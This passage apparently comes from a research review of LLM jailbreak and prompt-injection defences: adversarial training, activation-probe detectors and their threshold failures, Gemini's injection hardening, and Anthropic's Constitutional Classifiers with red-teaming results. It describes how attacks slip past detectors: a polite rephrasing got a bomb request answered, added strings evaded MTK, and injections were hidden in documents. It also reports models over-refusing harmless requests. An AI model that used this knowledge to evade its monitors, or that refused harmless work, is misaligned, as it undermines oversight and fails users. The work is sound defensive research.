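With β = 0.25, for example, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of a refusal are e² (about 7.4) times as high as in the original model. The loss rises beyond that point, so training doesn't keep increasing the odds of a refusal.

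Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights and attacked them with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to generate jailbreaks. None of these attacks was used in training. CAT made every model more robust on average, but PAIR still succeeded often against Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini. On Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT, compared with 40% for the R2D2 model. After CAPO, no attack succeeded against Phi-3-mini. However, they tested only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate of an attack that never succeeded in the test could still be about 7%.

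The attacks seem to be what improves robustness, because Gemma became no more robust when the team trained it with CAPO but without them. Training with a one-step attack protected the model about as well as training with ten rounds, though it reduced the model's usefulness slightly more. This is better than image classifiers might lead one to expect, since their one-step training can collapse without warning.

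### Why attacks that nobody can type still help

A shifted word vector usually matches no token in the vocabulary, so the model trains mostly on inputs that no user could send, and it isn't obvious that this should protect it against real attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models more resistant to word-vector attacks were also more resistant to GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their reported p-value of 0.0075 fits a comparison of only four models.

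Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, gave the first theoretical explanation. They studied a linear transformer, a much simplified language model that does regression. Its prompt is a series of worked examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) followed by a new x, whose y it has to predict. A matrix W turns each x into a vector, just as a real model looks up a vector for each word. The attacker imitates a jailbreak string by altering the last few examples in the prompt, and the defender imitates word-vector training by shifting the vectors by up to ε.

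Fu and Wang proved an upper bound on the model's error when the attacker alters the examples. The bound shrinks as the ε used in training grows, so training on shifted vectors gives some protection against altered inputs.

The bound also depends on the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches or shrinks its input in different directions. If W triples lengths in some direction, a change of 0.1 to the input in that direction moves the output vector by 0.3, which may be larger than the changes used in training. Very small singular values also make the bound worse. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT that grows with the variance of the singular values of the model's word-vector matrix. In tests on six real language models and six kinds of jailbreak, the penalty gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness than CAT alone.

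That gives the theory some support, but an upper bound can fall without the actual error falling, and linear regression doesn't involve refusing harmful requests. The theory helps explain the transfer from vectors to words, but it doesn't predict which jailbreaks the transfer will cover.

### Refusing to tell a story

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a defender has to measure usefulness as well. Mazeika and colleagues did this with MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 and a standard version of Mistral 7B scored 6.5, which looks like a modest loss of usefulness.

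Xhonneux and colleagues then chatted with the R2D2 model and found that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?" The harmful requests in common training sets are mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. As a result, it can refuse ordinary users' harmless requests, and attackers can easily get harmful answers by phrasing their requests as polite questions.

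The standard tests missed the problem for two reasons. Chat models receive each message wrapped in special markers that separate the user's words from the reply. Researchers usually include these markers when they measure safety but leave them out when they measure general knowledge, so a model can refuse nearly everything in real conversations and still do well on the knowledge test. MT-Bench does use the markers, but Xhonneux and colleagues think it missed the problem because of its different phrasing.

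On 40 harmless requests written in the same commanding style as the harmful ones, CAT and CAPO models refused far less often than the R2D2 model, though they also showed some sensitivity to phrasing. CAT and CAPO training also lowered scores on standard knowledge tests. For Zephyr 7B, CAT's scores were slightly worse than R2D2's.

The defender can choose how much usefulness to give up for robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different values of ε and β. A larger ε or a smaller β made the model harder to attack and less useful. The versions ranged from one that was very robust but had no usefulness left to one that was less robust but slightly more useful than the original. Readers can therefore learn very little about a defence of this kind from an attack success rate without a matching measure of how many harmless requests the model refuses.

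### Whether more computing power favours the defender

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how the effectiveness of attacks and defences changes as models grow and both sides use more compute. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification tasks, such as recognising spam or checking whether two passwords match. These need no judge, because an attack succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

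Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Mazeika and colleagues had also found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models from 7 to 70 billion weights. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the benefit of a larger model varied with the type of attack.

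In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues made 200 new GCG attacks against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, with only 1,000 attacks, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean inputs usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round took much more.

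How far the protection carried over depended mainly on how different the new attack was:

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG string at the end of the prompt | BEAST, a weaker search, also at the end | Protection carries over at every size |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG string at the end | Success falls from above 95% to below 75% for small models, with less benefit for large ones |
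| GCG string at the end | GCG string 90% of the way through | Large models keep most of the protection, small ones much less |
| GCG string at the end | GCG string at the start | No model is reliably protected |

The last result is striking because the attacker used the same search and only put the string in a different place. The team ran that test once for each model because it was expensive, but nothing in it suggests that making models larger solves the problem.

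To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues worked out how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on the spam task, given how much the defender has spent on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model roughly follow a line. The slope of that line is the exponent b in

attacker's cost = constant × (defender's cost)^b.

If b were 1, attacker and defender could both double their compute and the success rate would stay the same. The exponent was below 1 for every model size studied. With b = 0.5, for instance, a defender who doubles the training raises the compute the attacker needs by only 41%, and has to quadruple the training to double it. The exponent was even lower for attacks the model hadn't trained on.

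As the models got larger, though, the attacker needed more compute to overcome a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues expect that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. They are extrapolating well beyond their largest model, and mostly from results on classifiers. Their projection also depends on using GCG as the training attack. They point out that training on attacks that take less compute to generate, such as attacks on a model's internal numbers, could help the defender. But an attacker can also switch to a method that takes less compute, and a person who rewrites a prompt by hand may need almost none.

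### Gemini and instructions planted in documents

Google's Gemini models read people's emails and documents, where an attacker can plant a prompt injection. In 2025 Google DeepMind described how it fine-tuned Gemini on automatically generated injections. It continuously runs a suite of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of the model, and uses the results to help make later versions more resistant. This is adversarial training with an attack generator, on a much larger system than the open models above.

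A model should usually ignore an injection and complete the user's task, since a model that stops whenever it sees something suspicious also fails the user. For example, if someone asks for a summary of an email that contains a planted instruction, the model should write the summary and ignore the instruction. Each attack in the training data therefore has to come with a legitimate task.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the process Google was using by April 2026. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue. A program called Simula then generates variants of the catalogued attacks, which Google uses to retrain its separate filters and strengthen Gemini itself.

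According to Gavish, this training has made attacks on Gemini succeed less often without making the model less efficient at ordinary work. He gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the gain is or compare it with results on open models. Google holds back some of the generated variants to test its filters, but a good score on variants of catalogued attacks doesn't show how well Gemini would resist a new kind of attack.

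Adaptive attacks are a much harder test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used them to bypass 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, with success rates above 90% for most.

Retraining is also slow, so when a new injection needs an immediate response, Google first changes simple rules, for example to block a certain text pattern. Xu and colleagues add that each model needs its own fine-tuning, which requires computing power and good data. This need arises often at Google because it releases models quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists more than a dozen Gemini cards published or updated after Gavish's account, including one for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. An attack success rate measured on an older version can't be assumed to hold for these models.

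## Jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors with fixed thresholds

A detector is much quicker to adjust than a language model, because moving its threshold takes a few hundred benign prompts and no training. But the result depends on which prompts are used, and many detectors also depend on a stored set of examples to compare new prompts with. Tehabsim and colleagues tested both dependencies on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using twelve families of published jailbreaks.

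The study covers four detectors that use a model's internal signals. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's activations match a pattern typical of refusals. The linear probe is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer. MTK, the detector studied most closely, uses a prompt's neighbours at every layer.

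### How MTK scores a prompt

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, MTK, on a guess about how prompts move through a model's layers. A benign prompt should stay close to other benign prompts in every layer. A jailbreak should start near other harmful requests, because it contains one, and drift towards benign prompts in later layers.

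MTK's reference data are 800 benign prompts and 800 harmful requests. None of the harmful requests is a jailbreak, so every jailbreak family is an unseen attack for MTK. It scores a new prompt like this:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record the last token's activations at each layer.
2. At each layer, sort all 1,600 references by their distance from the prompt.
3. Find the k nearest benign references and average their places in that order.
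4. Measure how unusual the resulting list of averages is, using an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, fitted to the lists of benign prompts.

The average in step 3 can also be written as

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)/k,

where m_j is the number of malicious references that are closer to the prompt than its j-th nearest benign reference. Suppose k is 3 and the nearest references are, in order, benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious, benign. The benign ones are in places 1, 3 and 6, so r is about 3.3. If the three nearest references were all benign, r would be 2. MTK uses k = 10, so its lowest possible value is 5.5.

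Only the order of the references matters, so swapping a few can change a prompt's score even when the prompt and the model stay the same. The defender then uses the calibration data to set the threshold.

### Tidy prompts and real users

Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK caught 95% of one kind of jailbreak with a 5% false-positive rate on benign prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues got a similar result after setting thresholds on 200 Dolly prompts. On Llama-2, MTK caught 39 of 42 attacks made with a version of GCG and flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts.

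On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, the same thresholds flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts, depending on the model, which is more than the 9% or so that chance could explain. On WildChat, a second collection from real users, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% budget. (The twentieth was HiddenDetect on Mistral, and the count includes a fifth detector that reads only the text.)

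One cause is specific to MTK and the linear probe. Their reference data include 300 Dolly prompts, so other Dolly prompts resemble the references and get low scores, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. But GradSafe has no Dolly prompts among its references, and it still flagged 30.4% of benign ToxicChat prompts on Mistral. Detectors probably score real users' prompts as more unusual than curated instructions. Thresholds transferred much better between the two collections of real prompts, although not perfectly.

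*PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Adding such prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on curated examples, but many remained on examples from outside sources.

When the threshold was set using about 1,000 real prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. The higher threshold also missed many more attacks. On Llama-2, MTK caught 18 of the 42 GCG attacks, down from 39. The linear probe's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. Much of the detectors' apparent strength had therefore come from thresholds that would have flagged far too many ordinary users' prompts.

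### Families just below the threshold

The averages don't show the large differences between attack families. The next table gives MTK's AUROC and, after the comma, the share of attacks it caught at a threshold set to give a 5% false-positive rate on real prompts. Besides AutoDAN and PAIR, the table includes SAA, which combines a fixed template with an added string; Zulu, which translates the request into Zulu; and DrAttack, which splits the request into parts.

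| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
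| Average of all twelve | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

On Llama-3, MTK caught 1 of 500 SAA prompts despite an AUROC of 0.918. All 500 contained the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 more with different requests. MTK caught 0.7% of those, but it caught 96.9% when they removed the added string, so the string caused most of the misses.

MTK's isolation forest measures how unusual a prompt is, not how malicious it is, so a prompt with unusually few malicious references near it can also score high. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references near them than benign prompts did. This probably explains why SAA prompts outscored most benign prompts without reaching the top 5%.

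A detector can fail because its threshold is badly placed or because it ranks attacks below benign prompts. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect's AUROC against SAA was 0.090, so it rated the attacks as less suspicious than almost all benign prompts, and no usable threshold would have helped. MTK ranked the attacks fairly well, and on Llama-2 a slightly lower threshold would have caught them all. But a defender can't rely on lowering the threshold without knowing where the next attack family's scores will fall.

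Other detectors had the same problem as MTK. Of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. With thresholds set to allow 1% false positives, the best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK averaged between 12.5% and 36.9%.

Windowed perplexity, a much simpler detector, did better on SAA. It measures how improbable each stretch of text is to a language model, and it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even with the 1% budget. Its detection rate averaged only 8.5% to 17.1% over all twelve families, because most of the other families are written in fluent prose.

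Tehabsim and colleagues' detection rates count every attack prompt, whether or not it would have produced a harmful answer. When they checked 40 answers that HarmBench's automatic judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met their stricter standard of usable harmful help, so some of the missed attacks may not have worked. However, all the attacks were public and none targeted the detectors, so an adaptive attacker would probably evade detection more often.

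Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found the same gap in a language-model agent that reads prompt injections while using tools. At a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. Gao had set a minimum sample of 40 such cases in advance. Two other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant for 10%.

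Gao counted each task once, although the agent attempted it ten times, because people usually have to review a whole task rather than a single score. If each safe attempt has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, ten attempts have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of raising at least one alarm. Repeated attempts at one task also don't count as separate calibration data. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, a defender needs at least 59 independent benign tasks.

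### Swapping the references

Tehabsim and colleagues then varied MTK's reference data, first by drawing new references at random from the same collections. They kept the test prompts and the isolation forest's random settings fixed. MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the draw. The 100% in the table above comes from the random seed in MTK's released settings. Out of 50 seeds, the released ones gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on Llama-2. They don't speculate about why those seeds were chosen, but a single run with them clearly makes MTK look better than a typical seed would.

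Next, they replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with SAA prompts that weren't in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests instead. They refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold each time. The table gives the share of SAA prompts caught and, after the comma, the average share for the other eleven families. Each figure is an average over three reference sets, so the first row differs from the earlier table.

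| Malicious references | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| 200 SAA replacements | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, adding examples of the missed family fixed the problem and only modestly reduced detection of the others. On Mistral, it cut detection of the other eleven families from 47.2% to 9.5%, or to between 12% and 14% with two variants of the SAA prompts, and even SAA detection dropped. Tehabsim and colleagues don't fully explain the collapse. New references also change the scores of benign prompts, which changes the threshold. Adding examples of a new attack can therefore affect detection of every family at once, so a defender has to test the old attacks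 again.

Very small flaws in the references can also affect a detector's measured performance. Three badly formatted entries in MTK's reference set for Llama-2 were often close to SAA prompts. Across 50 draws, MTK's AUROC against SAA rose with the number of such entries (rank correlation 0.83), but they contributed little to the low detection rate at the 5% threshold.

Detectors that learn weights from their examples have a similar weakness. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 collections of malicious and benign prompts. The AUROC was above 0.99 for each of four models when the training and test prompts came from the same collections, but it fell by 8 to 16.5 points when Fomin tested on a collection left out of training.

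Part of the reason may be that a probe can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. A simple classifier using the model's internal features identified a prompt's collection with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so knowing the source of those prompts is enough to label them. The results also varied by model. When one collection of injections was left out of training, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the injections in it, while a probe on the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

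### A new model under an old threshold

A fixed threshold can also go wrong when the model changes but the users stay the same. In 18 tests on 16 public model updates, Shire and Kim (2026, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*) fitted linear probes to one version of a model, set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the next version.

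The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the tests. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, so a defender who monitored only AUROC would have missed the increase. AUROC depends only on how the prompts are ranked, and if an update raises every prompt's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same while many benign prompts cross the threshold.

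Scores can also move the other way. When Mistral's 7-billion-weight chat model was updated from its first version to its second, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its chat version, a bigger change than most companies make to a chatbot already in service. The other nine tests covered later updates, and the rate doubled in only two of them, though these tests also used different data and a different prompt format.

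Resetting the threshold needs no new labels. The defender runs stored benign prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the new quantile of their scores. This brought the false-positive rate back to about 1% in all nine of the first tests. But the stored prompts have to be clean. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, those 10 filled the 1% allowed above the threshold, and the reset threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

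Changing a prompt's wording can affect a detector in a similar way to changing the model. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested internal harmfulness scores on prompts that kept their meaning but changed in form. The changes degraded decisions at a fixed threshold more than they degraded AUROC. Some stronger changes also destroyed the ranking of prompts, which a new threshold can't fix.

### Injections that score as safe

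Prompt-injection detectors often read only the text, and many companies use them as released. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas tested three such detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Each estimates the probability that a text is an attack. Biswas set the fixed thresholds using the benign texts in a direct-injection dataset, allowing at most 1% false positives.

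The injections hidden in documents were of two kinds. Harmful ones inserted scams or misinformation. Hijacks contained nothing harmful but changed what the model did, for example by making it answer in another language.

| Test | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Harmful injections in documents missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
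| Hijacks in documents missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Benign documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Benign prompts with suspicious words flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The detectors did well on jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks their developers built them to catch. They missed more than half of the direct injections, even though the thresholds came from the same collection. On documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed most attacks and also flagged 39.7% of harmless documents, so moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. When Biswas reset the threshold on benign documents for a 1% false positive rate, ProtectAI-v2 missed over 98% of both harmful injections and hijacks. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 68.3% of the harmful injections and 96.0% of the hijacks.

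A further experiment varied the wording of the instructions and whether they stood alone or inside a document. Prompt-Guard-2 responded mainly to harmful wording. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 inside a document, even though being inside a document is what makes them an injection. Fomin also found that, on a larger collection that included the same source of documents, ProtectAI's detector caught 8% of indirect injections and Prompt-Guard-2 caught 37.3%.

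Biswas also prompted an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge whether a text contained an injection. It ranked hijacks well (AUROC 0.909), but at its fixed threshold it missed 80.5% of them and flagged only 0.1% of benign documents. A lower threshold would probably help this detector.

Many of the missed injections worked. Two small chat models with no other defence carried out 41% and 43% of all document injections, and missed attacks succeeded about as often as caught ones. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks that succeeded.

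### How an error of 0.06 can hide one of 0.91

When the detectors missed an attack, they usually gave it a score close to zero. Biswas measures this with "severity", the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's probability of an attack. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it.

That sounds worse than it is, because the thresholds were tiny. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a threshold of 0.004, so any attack it missed had to score below 0.004 and therefore have a severity above 0.996. Biswas points this out and adds that the missed attacks typically scored well below the thresholds, at about 0.001 to 0.007. These misses are still dangerous in practice, because a company that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would never send one with a score of 0.001.

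The usual check on such probabilities is the calibration error. It sorts inputs into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share of attacks in it:

calibration error = sum over groups of [ (inputs in the group / all inputs) × |average score − share of attacks| ].

For harmful injections in documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The test had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so even a useless detector could have a low overall error. For example, if a detector gave every input a score of 0, all 838 inputs would be in one group with an average score of 0. Attacks make up 60/838 of that group, so the calibration error would be only 0.072. On the attacks alone, the share of attacks is 1, so the error would be 1.

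Prompt-Guard-2's error of 0.062 is therefore only slightly better than that of a detector that does nothing. If 100 in a million requests were attacks, the do-nothing detector's error would be just 0.0001, so this check is less informative about attacks the rarer they are.

A detector with a large calibration error can still catch attacks. At its threshold of 0.004, the same Prompt-Guard-2 model caught 78.3% of those 60 attacks. A threshold uses only the order of the scores, so it can work even when the scores are poor estimates of probability. The calibration error matters when people or other software read a score of 0.01 as a 1% chance of an attack.

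Larger guard models, which are language models trained to label harmful text, also have unreliable confidence scores. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found larger calibration errors on jailbreak prompts than on the answers to them. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate classifiers, but its calibration error was noticeably higher than a rival's, as was the share of inputs it got wrong with over 90% confidence.

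Biswas's results on documents come from one source, with only 60 harmful injections and 150 hijacks, and the injected instruction was always at the end. The labels also took several attempts. An earlier version counted harmless instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, as attacks, and severity was near 0.99 with those labels as well as the final ones. Severity is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the miss rates and tests on live models are stronger evidence.

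### A probe trained on a million labelled passages

Most of these detectors are small or run on small models, and their developers had little data from real use. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model and far more data from real use in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a language model with 501 billion weights, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and answers that provide that help. The training data contained about a million labelled passages, and more than half of the conversations came from real deployment.

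The probe's thresholds were set so that at most 5% of benign validation sessions would raise an alarm. On new sessions from the same sources, the probe flagged 5.44% of benign sessions and caught 93.1% of harmful passages. With the same thresholds, the false-positive rate on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions was lower, at 0.56%, probably because the calibration sessions had been chosen to be difficult. On an outside set of short cybersecurity requests, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.73% of benign ones.

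A fixed threshold can carry over reasonably well when the calibration data are at least as hard as the traffic. A large model doesn't guarantee this. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained only partly solved.

Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label passages and left out those with uncertain labels, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. They also replayed successful attacks from an automated attacker that had no access to the probe. Without monitoring, the attacker had got Beam to carry out 77 of 88 kinds of forbidden behaviour. The probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88. An attacker who could see which attempts the probe blocked could start from the attacks it missed.

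## Safeguard classifiers trained on synthetic attacks or a few observed ones

Few defenders have a million labelled passages like those that Alfano and colleagues used, and none have examples of future jailbreaks. A language model can write much of the missing data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a model write harmful and harmless conversations from a list of rules. Another method, rapid response, has a model write many variations of a few successful jailbreaks. Both methods train a classifier on the generated text. The classifier works alongside the main model and blocks what it scores as dangerous.

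### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An untrained person would need correct answers to a long series of questions to build such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful.

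The rules, which the team calls a constitution, describe forbidden and allowed content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is allowed. The training data come from these rules in five steps:

1. A version of Claude without training to refuse writes questions for every category.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
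3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Software varies the results by translating them, rephrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
5. The team adds a pool of harmless material collected from contractors, because it chose not to use customers' conversations.

The fourth step still uses attack data because it requires knowing what jailbreaks look like. But the subject matter comes from written rules, so the team can cover a new danger by editing them.

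Adding synthetic examples of the allowed categories improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the classifiers were already trained on the pool of harmless material. A classifier that separates harmful from allowed content well can use a lower threshold without refusing more harmless requests.

One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the answer while Claude is writing it. The second has to judge unfinished text, although each training label describes a complete answer. During training, its score after t tokens is

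(1 − ω) × s_t + ω × (the highest of s₁, …, s_t),

where s_t is the classifier's raw score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Once ω is 1, a single high score counts for the rest of the answer. This matches how the system works in use, because it stops the answer for good as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. Starting with ω at 1 could make training unstable, since each answer would then teach the classifier only about its highest-scoring token.

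A classifier that reads the model's answer also needs less attack data. Even a completely new type of jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer, and the classifier has been trained on many of those.

To set the thresholds, the team tried many pairs of values and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms. On WildChat, the collection of real conversations, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations and flag at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, they could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points. Setting the thresholds therefore required labelled attacks as well as benign traffic.

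### Thousands of hours of attempts

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 participated actively. They were given ten weapons-related questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all of them. A language model graded each answer against a list of expected points, and an answer passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Participants knew how the system was built and learned which answers had passed, so they could adapt their attacks.

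They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard, but none answered more than five when answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for practical use. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons alone, with more allowed categories, more data and new thresholds. These blocked over 95% of a large set of generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude without them. The set included kinds of alteration that the team had kept out of training. But the team had chosen the thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks from this same set as possible, so the 95% may be slightly too high.

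The new classifiers added 23.7% to the compute required. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which is about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

People who ask about chemistry are refused more often than average. In real conversations on the subject, Claude refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. The classifiers' narrow subject also helped keep refusals low. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

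In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a version of Claude guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days. By the end, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours trying, and four had succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The four needed 50 hours on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, which gave people time to learn their weaknesses.

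The earlier test produced no universal jailbreak, but the public test produced one in a similar number of hours, which makes the earlier result look less reassuring. The classifiers made jailbreaking much slower, but a skilled person with a free week could still do it.

### A cheaper second version

The first version's output classifier checked the answer without the question, so attackers got past it by eliciting answers that looked harmless on their own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It took 50% more compute to run.

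To reduce compute, a smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier. This first stage doesn't refuse requests itself, so its threshold can be low. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on activations that Claude already produces, so it adds almost no compute.

Training the probe raises the same problem as training the output classifier, because a conversation labelled harmful may be harmless for most of its length. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time and give each position t the weight

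w_t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^(z) over all positions),

where z_t is the averaged score. Suppose a conversation has three positions with scores of −4, −4 and 3. Their weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so training uses the last position almost exclusively and doesn't teach the probe to suspect the harmless beginning. In a harmless conversation, the same weights put the emphasis on the position that came closest to a false alarm.

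The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and the combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. The next table compares the versions. A serious breach is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
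|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

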